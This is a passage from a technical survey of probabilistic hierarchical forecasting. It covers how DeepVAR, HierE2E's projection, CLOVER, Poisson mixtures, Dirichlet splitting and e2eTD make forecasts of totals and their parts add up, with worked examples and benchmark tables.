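The average improvement is 14% for the GP model and 7% for the transformer, but results vary widely between datasets. On Traffic, the method lowers the GP model's error by 41% and raises the transformer's by 37%. The transformer's state may already have captured most of what carries over between hours, leaving little to correct. That would fit its better starting score on Traffic but not the result on Electricity, where the transformer started behind the GP model and still got worse. A forecaster would need to check the method on held-out data before using it.

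Zheng and Sun also tried replacing the Gaussian with a multivariate t-distribution, which gives extreme values more probability. When the model treated errors as independent over time, the t-distribution did better on some datasets. The Gaussian matched it once they modeled the errors as correlated over time. Some of the apparent need for a richer output distribution may therefore come from this correlation.

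## Why DeepVAR forecasts do not add up, and the 2021 projection method

If a retailer gives DeepVAR the sales of every shop and the regional and national totals, its forecasts for the totals won't equal the sums of its forecasts for the shops. The mismatch comes from the mathematical form of the forecast, so longer training or a richer output distribution doesn't fix it. In 2021, researchers at Amazon added a step that moves each sampled forecast to the nearest set of values that adds up, and trained the network with that step in place.

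### Why the samples don't add up

Take one total and two parts, and let g be the gap between them:

$$g = y_{\text{total}} - y_1 - y_2 = a^{\top}y, \qquad a = (1, -1, -1)^{\top}.$$

If the forecast is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the gap is also Gaussian, with mean $a^{\top}\mu$ and variance $a^{\top}\Sigma a$. This variance is positive because DeepVAR's Σ is positive definite. A Gaussian with positive variance gives zero probability to any single value, including a gap of zero, so a sample adds up with probability zero even if the means add up exactly.

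How large the gaps are depends on the form of Σ. With the low-rank-plus-diagonal form,

$$a^{\top}\Sigma a = d_{\text{total}} + d_1 + d_2 + \lVert V^{\top}a \rVert^2 .$$

Even if the shared factors describe the hierarchy perfectly, so that the last term is zero, separate noise with a variance of 1 for each series gives the gap a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.7. With a diagonal Σ and standard deviations of 10 for the total and 6 for each part, the gap has a variance of 100 + 36 + 36 = 172 and a standard deviation of 13.1. Assuming the means add up, only about 6% of samples would then add up to within one unit.

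Normalizing flows have the same problem. Any distribution with a density over all N values gives zero probability to the plane of outcomes that add up, because the plane has no volume. *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting* (2022) also notes that none of the earlier work on multivariate forecasting ensures coherence.

It may seem that training should cure this, since every past observation has a gap of exactly zero. The Gaussian loss splits into one part for the gap and another for everything else given the gap. If s² is the predicted variance of the gap, the first part is, up to a constant,

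$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(a^{\top}\mu)^2}{s^2} + \log s^2\right].$$

If the predicted means add up, the first term vanishes and the loss keeps falling as s² approaches zero. Training can keep shrinking the gap but never closes it. In practice the means are slightly off as well, and the loss is lowest when s equals their typical (root mean square) gap. If that gap is 2 units, the best s is 2. A diagonal Σ can't shrink the gap much at all, because s² is then the sum of three variances, each of which also has to match the real spread of its own series.

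A plain VAR, unlike DeepVAR, produces coherent forecasts if it is fitted to coherent data by least squares with the same inputs in every equation. Each coefficient for the total then equals the sum of the corresponding coefficients for the parts. The residuals add up too, so the estimated Σ is singular, with zero variance in the direction that would break the sum, and the samples are coherent. DeepVAR lacks this property because it fits a nonlinear network by gradient descent and requires a positive definite Σ. The lasso, which Salinas and colleagues used for their VAR, generally removes it too.

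Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, report a nonzero coherence error for DeepVAR on each of five hierarchies. The error ranges from 0.19 for road traffic to about 70,000 for the larger of two Australian tourism datasets, but these sizes aren't comparable because the series have very different units.

Incoherent samples may also worsen the later steps of a forecast, because DeepVAR feeds them back into a network trained only on inputs that add up.

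### Projecting a sample

Suppose DeepVAR draws a total of 100 and parts of 60 and 45. The parts sum to 105, so the gap is −5. The nearest point that adds up shares this gap equally among the three values, raising the total by 5/3 and lowering each part by 5/3:

$$(100,\ 60,\ 45) \;\rightarrow\; (101.67,\ 58.33,\ 43.33).$$

For a general hierarchy, list the aggregate series first, so that the summing matrix S is a block C on top of an identity matrix. The constraints are then

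$$Ay = 0, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} I & -C \end{pmatrix},$$

with one row of A for each aggregate. The projection finds the y that minimizes $\lVert y - \bar y\rVert^2$ subject to Ay = 0, where $\bar y$ is the original sample. At the nearest point, the correction is a combination of the rows of A, so $\hat y = \bar y - A^{\top}\lambda$ for some vector λ. Requiring $A\hat y = 0$ gives $\lambda = (AA^{\top})^{-1}A\bar y$, and therefore

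$$\hat y = M\bar y, \qquad M = I - A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}A.$$

For the three series,

$$M = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

M depends only on the hierarchy, so a program can compute it once before training. The inverse in M always exists because $AA^{\top} = I + CC^{\top}$. The tourism dataset has 555 series, 304 of them bottom series, so the matrix to invert is 251 by 251. Ordinary least-squares reconciliation uses the same M, so the arithmetic was not new in 2021.

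This projection never moves a sample further from the truth, measured by the squared distance over all series together. The true outcome y lies on the plane, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert \bar y - y\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar y - \hat y\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2 .$$

Projection can still make a single series less accurate. If the true values are 105, 60 and 45, the sample above had both parts exactly right. Projection cuts the error in the total from 5 to 3.33 but puts each part off by 1.67. The squared distance from the true values falls from 25 to 16.7.

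Equal sharing is questionable when a hierarchy is wide. If a total has 200 parts and the gap is 201 units, the total and every part each move by one unit. That is negligible for the total but large for a shop that sells two units a day. *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series* raises this objection, noting that the standard orthogonal projection treats errors in all the base forecasts equally. Utkarsh and colleagues give a more general formula, with a matrix Q that weights the distance:

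$$P = I - Q^{-1}A^{\top}(AQ^{-1}A^{\top})^{-1}A .$$

Setting Q to the identity gives M. Setting $Q^{-1} = \Sigma$ gives an oblique projection that moves more uncertain series further. With variances of 100, 36 and 36, the sample above becomes (102.9, 58.95, 43.95).

### Training through the projection

Rangapuram, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series*, built the projection into DeepVAR. Later papers call the resulting model HierE2E ("hierarchical end-to-end"), and the hierarchical DeepVAR in GluonTS is based on it. Part of its appeal is that it can save teams work. Sveçla (2023), in *Hierarchical Data Forecasting for the Business Sector*, describes an internship in Amazon's supply-chain department, where teams waited for one another's forecasts and then spent a lot of time aligning them by hand.

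Following Sveçla's account, one training step works like this:

1. The recurrent network reads the previous values of all N series, aggregates included, and outputs a mean and a variance for each.
2. The program draws a vector z of independent standard normal noise and computes a sample, $\bar y_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t \odot z$, where σ is the vector of standard deviations.
3. It multiplies the sample by M, so that the values add up.
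4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, it compares the projected samples with the actual values to get the loss.
5. It adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent, working back through the projection and the sampling.

Step 5 requires differentiating through a random draw. The reparameterization trick in step 2 makes this possible by drawing the noise first, then calculating the sample from the noise and the network's outputs. If the total has a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and a noise value of 0.5, the sample is 100 + 10 × 0.5 = 105. Raising the mean by 1 raises the sample by 1, and raising the standard deviation by 1 raises it by 0.5. The program can therefore calculate how each output affects the loss.

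The projection links the levels during training. If the network raises its mean for the total by 1, the projected total rises by 0.67 and each part by 0.33, so the losses on the parts also affect what the network learns about the total. Amazon's *New take on hierarchical time series forecasting improves accuracy* presents this link as a main benefit over forecasting first and reconciling later, because the smoother totals can inform the forecasts for single products.

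Projection can also make accurate forecasts worse. If the forecast for the total is 30 too low and the two parts are right, projection leaves the total 20 too low and makes each part 10 too low. End-to-end training should reduce errors of this kind if they recur in the training data, but it can't prepare the model for new ones.

HierE2E can't use DeepVAR's joint Gaussian loss on the projected forecast. Projection turns the covariance into $M\Sigma M^{\top}$, which is singular, so the log-determinant in the loss is minus infinity. Instead, it can compute the CRPS or a quantile loss for each series from its samples. It can also estimate a mean and variance from the samples and use the likelihood of a distribution with that mean and variance.

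To forecast, the method uses DeepVAR's sampling loop but projects each sample before feeding it back into the network. The network's inputs therefore add up at every step, as they did in training.

Sampling slows training: Utkarsh and colleagues found that each pass through the data took 3.3 to 4.6 times as long with 100 samples per training step as with a method that projects the means and variances directly and computes the CRPS by formula. The faster method took about twice as long as a network without constraints.

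### The diagonal covariance

DeepVAR can output a full or low-rank Σ, but HierE2E uses a diagonal one. According to Sveçla, this is because bottom series in industrial data are often too sparse for a network to learn any covariance between them.

Suppose two products each sell on 5% of days. Both sell on the same day about 0.9 times a year if their sales are independent, and about 2.6 times if the correlation is 0.1. One year of data is barely enough to distinguish the two cases. Yet in the earlier example with 100 series, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair more than triples the standard deviation of the total. *Large Scale Hierarchical Industrial Demand Time-Series Forecasting incorporating Sparsity* (2024) describes this kind of sparsity in data from a large chemical company, where it affects the aggregates much less than the series below them. The argument is weaker against a low-rank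 Σ, because its few factors are estimated from all the pairs together.

At each time step, HierE2E draws independent values for all the series, and only the projection correlates them. Négiar and colleagues object that not modeling these correlations directly could make the forecasts less accurate. HierE2E is still a single multivariate model because, as *DeepHGNN* points out, the mean and variance of each series depend on the past values of all of them. Feeding samples back also creates some dependence between series at later steps, as it does in any diagonal DeepVAR.

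Take independent errors with variances of 100 for the total and 36 for each part. After projection, the covariance matrix is

$$M\Sigma M^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 52.4 & 26.2 & 26.2 \\ 26.2 & 31.1 & -4.9 \\ 26.2 & -4.9 & 31.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two parts now have a covariance of −4.9, or a correlation of −0.16. The variance of the total has fallen from 100 to 52.4 because the projection averages the three forecasts as if they were independent. But they come from one network and the same data, so their errors are probably related, and the narrower forecast may understate the uncertainty.

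For two parts, the covariance after projection is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \frac{v_{\text{total}} - 2v_1 - 2v_2}{9},$$

where the v's are the variances that the network outputs. These variances alone fix its sign and size. Suppose two shops really have a standard deviation of 10 each and a correlation of 0.8, so the variance of their total is 360. If the network outputs these variances correctly, the projected covariance is (360 − 400)/9 = −4.4. The sign is wrong, and the standard deviation of the total comes out at 13.5 instead of 19.0.

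End-to-end training can correct this. If the network outputs a variance of 800 for the total and 20 for each part, the projected forecast has exactly the right variances (360, 100 and 100) and the right covariance, 80. Gradient descent can find such values because the loss depends on the spread of the projected total, which in turn depends on the covariance of the parts. This correction is a good reason to train through the projection rather than add it to a finished model, although the network's outputs before projection are then no longer sensible forecasts by themselves.

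The projection depends less on the network to model correlations when the total has more parts. Suppose the 100 weakly correlated series from the earlier example are shops, whose total has a standard deviation of 330. If the network outputs the correct variances but draws every shop and the total independently, the projected shops have a correlation of 0.09 and their total has a standard deviation of 327. When a total has many parts, the projection leaves it almost unchanged and moves all the parts up or down together to match it.

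The projection can't model the dependence between each pair of series separately. If umbrellas, raincoats and sunglasses share one total and have equal variances before projection, every pair gets the same covariance, even though sunglasses sales should move opposite to the other two. A full covariance matrix for the 200 bottom series in the road traffic hierarchy has 20,100 distinct variances and covariances, while HierE2E controls their dependence with 207 variances. Rangapuram and colleagues' design allows users to add a normalizing flow between sampling and projection for more flexibility.

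The oblique projection is more restrictive. With a diagonal Σ and $Q^{-1} = \Sigma$, the covariance of two parts of a single total is

$$-\frac{v_1 v_2}{v_{\text{total}} + \sum_i v_i},$$

which is negative whatever variances the network outputs. End-to-end training can't make it positive.

### The results

The table compares DeepVAR as it stands, DeepVAR with a projection added after training, and a network trained through the projection. The figures come from two later papers. *End-to-End Modeling of Hierarchical Time Series* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists the 2021 results for HierE2E on three datasets, and the other columns come from Utkarsh and colleagues. All figures are scaled CRPS (lower is better). The classical baselines that appear in both papers have identical scores, so the two papers seem to share the 2021 evaluation settings.

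| Dataset | Series (bottom series) | DeepVAR | Oblique projection after training | Trained through oblique projection | HierE2E, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 57 (32) | 0.0382 | 0.0458 | 0.0361 | – |
| Tourism | 89 (56) | 0.0925 | 0.1007 | 0.0989 | 0.0834 |
| Tourism-L | 555 (304) | 0.1581 | 0.1769 | 0.1552 | 0.1520 |
| Traffic | 207 (200) | 0.0400 | 0.0710 | 0.0550 | 0.0376 |
| Wiki | 199 (150) | 0.2294 | 0.2647 | 0.2121 | – |

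Adding the projection after training gives a worse CRPS than plain DeepVAR on every dataset, by 9% to 20% on four of them and by 78% on Traffic. This doesn't contradict the Pythagoras argument, which concerns the squared distance of single samples under the orthogonal projection. The CRPS also depends on the spread of the forecasts, and projecting after training narrows them with no check that they remain calibrated.

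The fairest test of end-to-end training compares the two columns with the oblique projection. Training through the projection lowers the error on all five datasets, by 2% on Tourism and 12% to 23% on the others. Some of this reduction might come from the loss function, since Utkarsh and colleagues trained one version of the late-projection model with the CRPS and another with the likelihood, and don't specify which version produced these scores.

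It is less clear whether HierE2E is more accurate than unconstrained DeepVAR. Its 2021 scores are lower (better) by 10% on Tourism, 6% on Traffic and 4% on Tourism-L, but only the Tourism difference is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. When Utkarsh and colleagues reran HierE2E, it scored worse than DeepVAR on four of the five datasets. The results tentatively suggest that end-to-end training provides coherence with little or no loss of accuracy, while a late projection noticeably reduces it.

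Neither the oblique nor the orthogonal projection is clearly better across datasets. In Utkarsh and colleagues' end-to-end model, switching from oblique to orthogonal lowers the error from 0.0361 to 0.0286 on Labour and from 0.0989 to 0.0824 on Tourism, but raises it by 10% on Traffic and by less than 2% on the other two datasets.

Wang and colleagues' results give some support to the diagonal Σ. In their comparison, a DeepVAR with a rank-5 covariance and a copula, but no reconciliation, has a scaled CRPS of 0.0583 on Traffic, 0.0991 on Tourism and 0.1781 on Tourism-L, worse than the diagonal DeepVAR on all three. The copula could be responsible instead of the covariance. The scaled CRPS also measures only marginal forecasts, although it does penalize a badly calibrated total because the aggregates are scored too.

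HierE2E also beats most of the classical methods, but some of that lead arises because several of them produce only point forecasts, which the score penalizes. If outcomes are Gaussian, a perfect point forecast scores about 41% worse than a calibrated distribution around the same center. On Tourism-L, the best classical method in Wang and colleagues' table, a version of MinT, scores 0.1609, only 6% worse than HierE2E, so its point forecasts could easily be more accurate. The one baseline designed for whole distributions, which combines the algorithm of Ben Taieb and colleagues with MinT, beats HierE2E on Tourism with a score of 0.0771 but does much worse than HierE2E on Traffic, at 0.0677.

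These datasets are also small for a neural network. Tourism has 36 quarterly observations, and the test horizon is eight quarters. For Traffic, the horizon is only one day, so HierE2E never feeds a sample back in as input, and all the correlation in its forecast comes from the projection.

### Negative sales and fractional counts

Projection can produce negative sales forecasts. In a wide hierarchy, it moves every series by the same amount, so the smallest series are most at risk of falling below zero. Nixtla's *Reconciliation Diagnostics*, part of the documentation for an open-source forecasting library, lists negative values among the problems to check for after reconciliation.

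Replacing the negative values with zero breaks the sum again. In the earlier example, a total of 2 and parts of 0 and 5 project to 3, −1 and 4. Setting the −1 to zero makes the parts add up to 4, while the total is still 3. The alternative is to find the nearest point that adds up and has no negative values, which is (3.5, 0, 3.5). Sveçla explains that HierE2E can accommodate this because methods exist for differentiating through any convex optimization problem. But the projection is no longer a fixed matrix M, so the program has to solve a separate optimization problem for each sample.

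The method also needs continuous data. A total of 3 with parts of 1 and 1 projects to 2.67, 1.33 and 1.33, but unit sales must be whole numbers. Rounding could make the values incoherent again. For a product that sells nothing on most days, the samples would almost never be exactly zero.

Training has a similar difficulty with counts. If the network outputs the mean of a count distribution, a small increase in the mean usually leaves a sampled count unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, for example from 2 to 3. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to improve the network. Négiar and colleagues note that HierE2E could replace the Gaussian with almost any continuous distribution, because it only needs samples that the program can differentiate.

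### Hierarchies in time

A hierarchy can also consist of the same series at different time scales. *Deep Learning-Based Probabilistic Hierarchical Reconciliation for Hydrological and Water Resources Forecasting* (2024) gives the example of a weekly forecast from one model and seven daily forecasts from another, which may not sum to the weekly figure. Rangapuram, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) extended the earlier work to this problem in *Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Hierarchies*. They argue that businesses need short-term forecasts for operations and long-term ones for strategy, and that training a separate model for each leads to inconsistent decisions.

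The projection formula stays the same, with one row of A for each week. If the weekly sample is 700 and the seven daily samples add up to 732, the projection spreads the gap of −32 over the eight values. The week rises by 4 to 704 and each day falls by 4, so the days also add up to 704.

DeepVAR's sampling loop makes a weekly constraint less convenient to enforce than a regional one. The program can project the regional values at each time step, before it feeds the sample back into the model. A weekly constraint covers seven daily steps, so the program can project only after it has drawn all seven days, when it has already computed Tuesday's forecast from Monday's unadjusted value.

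### A transformer with a flow

Wang and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, removed the projection. They object that M is fixed and that the learned parameters play no part in revising the forecasts. This is true of M, but the network learns to produce samples that work well after M has changed them.

In their model, a transformer reads the past values of all series and produces a vector that summarizes every level. A Real NVP flow then uses this vector to turn noise into a joint sample of the bottom series only. Multiplying the sample by S gives the aggregates, so the forecasts add up automatically. The flow can also represent skewed distributions and nonlinear dependence between particular series, which a diagonal Gaussian with a projection can't.

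The table gives their scaled CRPS. The last dataset covers 39 series of traffic on the servers of Ant Group's payment service Alipay.

| Model | Traffic | Tourism | Tourism-L | Alipay servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HierE2E | 0.0376 | 0.0834 | 0.1520 | 0.0530 |
| Transformer alone | 0.0377 | 0.0815 | 0.1471 | 0.0417 |
| Transformer with flow and summing | 0.0217 | 0.0611 | 0.1135 | 0.0314 |

The full model's error is 25% to 42% lower than HierE2E's. On the three public datasets, the transformer alone scores about the same as HierE2E, so nearly all the improvement there comes from the last stage. Wang and colleagues added the flow and the summing together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Summing seems unlikely to be enough, because the same paper tested an ordinary transformer that forecasts the bottom series separately and adds them up, and it did no better than 0.0621 on Traffic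 and 0.1102 on Tourism. A joint distribution for the bottom series may therefore be worth learning, at least on these datasets, despite the sparsity argument for a diagonal Σ.

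## Models that add up by construction, or nearly so, 2021 to 2026

Wang and colleagues' flow model forecasts only the bottom series and multiplies each sample by the summing matrix S, so its forecasts always add up. The totals have no separate forecasts to reconcile. This method works with almost any forecaster, and several other models use it, differing mainly in how they describe the dependence between the bottom series. Two more models forecast a total first and split it at random among its parts. Another group penalizes gaps between the totals and the sums of their parts but doesn't rule them out.

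### Summing bottom-level samples

If a sample has sales of 60 and 45 for two shops, the total in that sample is 105. This meets the formal definition of coherence, because the complete outcome falls in S(B) exactly when the bottom-level sample falls in B. It holds however accurate the shop forecasts are.

Hierarchies can cross, as region and purpose of travel do in the tourism data, because S can add up the same series both ways. A company that redraws its sales regions can also change S without retraining the model, as Olivares, Meetei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Probabilistic Hierarchical Forecasting with Deep Poisson Mixtures*.

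The drawback is that the forecast for the total is only as good as the joint forecast for the parts. The variance of the total is the sum of every entry in the bottom-level covariance matrix:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_{\text{total}}) = \sum_i \Sigma_{ii} + \sum_{i \neq j} \Sigma_{ij}.$$

For the 304 bottom series in the larger tourism dataset, this means summing 304 variances and 92,112 covariances, so even weak correlations matter, as in the earlier example with 100 series.

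Errors in the means add up too. If all 304 forecasts are one unit too high, the total is 304 units too high, and there is no separate forecast of the total to correct it. To limit this problem, the models below use the history of the aggregates as an input, include the totals in the training loss, or forecast the upper levels first.

### CLOVER

CLOVER, which Négiar and colleagues developed at Amazon, uses the covariance D + VVᵀ from the 2019 models, but only for the bottom series. For each future step, the program draws separate noise z for every series and a few shared factors f, and computes

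$$\hat y_{\text{bottom}} = \mu + \sigma \odot z + Vf.$$

The network outputs μ, σ and V. For example, two shops might have means of 50 and 30, each with a noise variance of 36 (a standard deviation of 6) and a loading of 4 on one shared factor. If the noise is 0.5 standard deviations for the first shop and −1 for the second, and the factor is 1, the shops sell 50 + 3 + 4 = 57 and 30 − 6 + 4 = 28 units, and the total is 85.

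Each shop has a variance of 36 + 4² = 52, and their covariance is 4 × 4 = 16. The variance of the total is therefore 52 + 52 + 2 × 16 = 136. If the shops had the same marginal distributions but were independent, it would be 104. With loadings of 4 and −4, which might suit two shops that compete for the same customers, it would be 72.

The difference is much larger with more shops. If 200 shops all have these variances and loadings, their separate noise adds 7,200 to the variance of the total, while the shared factor adds (200 × 4)² = 640,000. The standard deviation of the total is 804, compared with 102 if the shops were independent. In a wide hierarchy, the uncertainty of the total comes almost entirely from the shared factors. Négiar and colleagues used between 5 and 20 factors, depending mostly on the available memory.

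CLOVER's encoder is a stack of convolutions, and the model has no recurrent state. The convolutions combine past values at fixed distances, such as 1, 7, 14 and 28 days for road traffic. The encoder processes the history of every series, including the aggregates, so the smoother totals can improve the forecasts for the parts. Separate small networks encode the calendar and fixed facts, such as the state a region belongs to.

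A cross-series layer then takes the encoded histories of all the series and adds a correction to each bottom series. Like the coefficient matrices in a vector autoregression, it lets heavy traffic on one road raise the forecast for another. The layer helped a lot on the road data, but Négiar and colleagues warn that it can pick up false relationships when many series share long-run trends. For Australian employment, which has such trends, they switch the layer off by setting its size to zero.

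The last part of CLOVER's network outputs μ, σ and V for all future steps at once. This avoids the errors that build up when a model feeds its own samples back in. But the program draws new noise and new factors at every step, so an unexpectedly busy Monday in one sample has no effect on that sample's Tuesday. CLOVER's forecast for a week's total sales will therefore usually be too narrow.

#### Clipping at zero

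The program clips negative bottom-level values to zero before summing them, so the totals still match. Clipping after a projection breaks this match. Clipping also gives slow-selling products a realistic chance of zero sales. If a product has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 before clipping, 31% of its samples become zero.

Clipping also changes the rest of the distribution. In this example, the mean rises from 1 to 1.4, and the covariance formula no longer holds exactly. The network can learn to compensate because the training loss uses the clipped samples. The positive values can still be fractional, so a sample may contain 1.7 umbrellas.

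#### Training on CRPS or the energy score

CLOVER's usual training loss is the CRPS, estimated from samples and summed over all series at all levels. The reparameterization trick lets gradients pass back through the summing and clipping to μ, σ and V. Négiar and colleagues also tried training on the likelihood, which was much less reliable on the road data, mostly because a few runs went badly wrong. They also found that the CRPS needs few samples per training step, which saves memory.

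The CRPS scores one series at a time, but the network can still learn correlations by training on it because the totals are among the series scored. If CLOVER gave each of the two shops described above the correct variance of 52 but a loading of zero, its forecast for the total would have a variance of 104 instead of the true 136. That forecast would score worse on average than one with the correct variance, so gradient descent would tend to increase the loadings.

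This signal covers only the sums that appear in the hierarchy. Suppose umbrellas and raincoats have a covariance of 80, and each has a covariance of −40 with sunglasses. The three covariances sum to zero, so the variance of the total is the same as if the products were independent. If the hierarchy has no other total for these products, the CRPS can't distinguish this case from independence. The energy score can, because it compares whole vectors, and CLOVER can use it as the training loss instead.

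CLOVER suits continuous, non-negative data with crossing hierarchies, especially if one series helps to predict another. It needs the history of every series in the hierarchy, both to train and to forecast. Négiar and colleagues tested it on the Ecuadorian grocery chain Favorita, which has 217,944 combinations of product and store. They forecast one product at a time, across 54 stores and their cities and states. This produces a joint forecast across stores but not across products, so it can't give the distribution of a store's total sales. Négiar and colleagues note that a Gaussian may describe extreme outcomes poorly.

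### The Deep Poisson Mixture Network

Olivares and colleagues designed their model for counts. It describes the future as a small number of scenarios, each with its own expected sales for every series at every future step. Within a scenario, the actual sales are independent and follow Poisson distributions, whose variance equals their mean. With K scenarios of probability $w_k$ and rates $\lambda_{i,k,t}$, the joint forecast is

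$$P(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{i,t} \text{Poisson}(y_{i,t} \mid \lambda_{i,k,t}).$$

To draw a sample, the program picks one scenario for all the series and then draws each count separately, so the series depend on each other only through the shared scenario.

Suppose a week has a 30% chance of being wet, with expected sales of 10 umbrellas and 8 raincoats, and a 70% chance of being dry, with expected sales of 2 umbrellas and 1 raincoat. Sales of the two products are independent given the weather, but their overall correlation is 0.76. The variance of total sales is 54.8, compared with 31.2 if the products had the same marginal distributions but were independent.

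Independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count, so the forecast for the total needs no sampling. That forecast is a mixture of the same two scenarios, with rates of 10 + 8 = 18 and 2 + 1 = 3. For a larger hierarchy, the program multiplies the rates in each scenario by the summing matrix.

The covariance between any two future values also has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_{i,t},\, y_{j,s}) = \sum_{k} w_k(\lambda_{i,k,t} - \bar\lambda_{i,t})(\lambda_{j,k,s} - \bar\lambda_{j,s}),$$

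where the bars denote averages over the scenarios. For the variance of a single value, the average rate is added on. This is another low-rank-plus-diagonal covariance, with a rank of at most K − 1. A scenario lasts for the whole forecast, so unlike CLOVER, the model can also link Monday's sales to Tuesday's.

#### Training in groups

Computing the joint likelihood of all series is practical only for small hierarchies. Olivares and colleagues therefore train on groups, such as neighboring regions, and treat the groups as independent in the loss. When forecasting, they rejoin the groups by matching scenarios with the same weight, so that scenario 3 in one group occurs together with scenario 3 in the others.

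The loss doesn't measure whether these scenarios belong together. If scenario 3 means high sales in every group, the combined forecast has all the groups rising together, even if their sales are unrelated. Olivares and colleagues tested an extreme case on the tourism data, making each series its own group. The forecasts for individual series were good, but those for the upper levels were less sharp than when they trained on real groups. The groups therefore need to reflect some advance knowledge of which series are related.

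The mixture suits crossing hierarchies and count data, including sparse counts. It is a poor fit for fractional data, such as the weight of groceries sold or the share of time that cars occupy a road lane. It also can't represent a series whose variance is below its mean, because differences between scenarios only add to the Poisson variance, which equals the mean.

Large counts are difficult to model for a related reason. A scenario with a rate of 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 100, so if the next scenario has a rate of 12,000, the forecast gives almost no probability to values near 11,000. Large totals therefore need many closely spaced scenarios. Zambon and colleagues raise a similar objection for retail, where the same family of mixtures has to describe both sporadic sales of single products and smooth totals.

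### Splitting a total at random

Classical top-down methods split the total by fixed shares, so the shops' forecasts are all perfectly correlated. *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting*, a 2023 paper from Google, makes the shares random.

The model draws the grand total from a negative binomial distribution. It then draws the shares of the next level from a Dirichlet distribution, whose samples are non-negative fractions that sum to 1. With two parts and parameters of 60 and 40, the average shares are 60% and 40%, each with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Parameters of 6 and 4 give the same averages but a standard deviation of 14.8 points. If the total is 100 and the model draws shares of 55% and 45%, the parts are 55 and 45. The model then splits each part in the same way until it reaches the bottom level.

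How steady the shares are determines the correlation between the parts. With a total that has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the two cases are:

| Dirichlet parameters | Standard deviations of the parts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 13.0 and 9.4 | 0.58 |
| 6 and 4 | 19.3 and 17.1 | −0.40 |

In both cases the total keeps its standard deviation of 20. If the shares are steady, the parts rise and fall with the total. If they are volatile, one part mostly rises when the other falls.

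One network serves every family in the tree, where a family is a parent and its children. It encodes each child's past shares together with the parent's history, then uses attention to combine information across the children. It outputs the Dirichlet parameters and a negative binomial forecast for the parent. Training maximizes the likelihood of the actual shares and parent values, so it doesn't need samples. The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of series, and each training batch needs only one family.

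#### The argument for starting at the top

The Google paper also compares bottom-up and top-down forecasting in theory. Suppose a total depends linearly on d inputs, and each of its K children receives a random share that doesn't depend on those inputs. A bottom-up forecaster estimates d coefficients for every child, while a top-down forecaster estimates d coefficients for the total and K average shares. With 100 children, 10 inputs, 1,000 observations, volatile shares, and as much signal as noise in the total, the paper's formulas imply that the bottom-up method's avoidable error is at least 8.5 times the top-down method's.

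But the setup favors the top-down method because all the children respond to the inputs in the same way, which wouldn't be true if a holiday helped beach shops and hurt city ones. The proof also covers only fixed historical shares, not the shares the network predicts.

#### Limits of the Dirichlet model

The model works only for non-negative data in a single tree. If a program splits the tourism total once by region and once by purpose, the two breakdowns generally give different numbers of holiday visitors to Sydney. The paper therefore treats the geographic and travel hierarchies as separate problems.

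It also handles sparse data poorly. A Dirichlet share is never exactly zero, so whenever the total is positive, the model forecasts some sales for every product, even if only a fraction of a unit. During training, the program has to add a small constant to the actual shares because the likelihood breaks down at zero.

Dependence within a family is also limited, because the Dirichlet distribution makes every pair of shares negatively correlated. The model can't represent a tendency for umbrellas and raincoats to gain share from sunglasses together in an unexpected wet week. The network can predict such a shift only if its inputs signal it beforehand.

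### e2eTD

e2eTD ("end-to-end top-down"), the method that Zambon and colleagues published in 2026, also splits totals at random, but it produces whole numbers and has no neural network. It forecasts only a few smooth upper-level series and estimates everything below them from past data. One test used Walmart's sales of 3,049 products in ten stores. With all its aggregates, the hierarchy has 42,840 series, of which e2eTD forecasts 154, or 0.36%. On the Favorita data the share is 0.28%. The method has five steps:

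1. Choose a set of upper-level series that together cover all the bottom series. For Walmart, the lowest chosen level is each department in each store.
2. Forecast each chosen series separately with exponential smoothing. The inputs can include holidays or promotions.
3. Reconcile these forecasts, treating them as Gaussian, and draw joint samples for the lowest chosen level. Round the samples and set negative values to zero.
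4. Split each sampled department total at random among its products.
5. Add up the product samples to get all the other totals.

For the fourth step, consider a department with two products. If the sampled total is 3, the possible splits are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). The program estimates the joint distribution of the two products' past sales and gives each split a probability in proportion to it:

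$$P(j,\, z-j) = \frac{\hat\pi(j,\, z-j)}{\sum_{k=0}^{z} \hat\pi(k,\, z-k)},$$

where z is the total and $\hat\pi$ the estimated distribution. If the products' sales are independent Poisson counts with averages of 2 and 1, the probabilities that the first product sells 0, 1, 2 or 3 units are 4%, 22%, 44% and 30%.

Real sales vary more than Poisson counts and aren't independent. The program therefore uses a negative binomial for each series that varies too much for a Poisson, and joins the two series' distributions with a one-parameter copula. It sets this parameter from the rank correlation of past sales, weighting recent days more heavily. If the products tend to sell well on the same days, the copula makes lopsided splits less likely. In Zambon and colleagues' tests, the copula clearly helped on the Favorita data but made almost no difference on Walmart's.

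For a larger department, the program repeatedly splits the products into two halves. In one Walmart department with 416 products, it first divides the department total between two groups of 208. It then divides each group's total between two groups of 104, and so on down to single products. Each split needs only a two-dimensional distribution. The procedure takes about four minutes for Walmart on a laptop.

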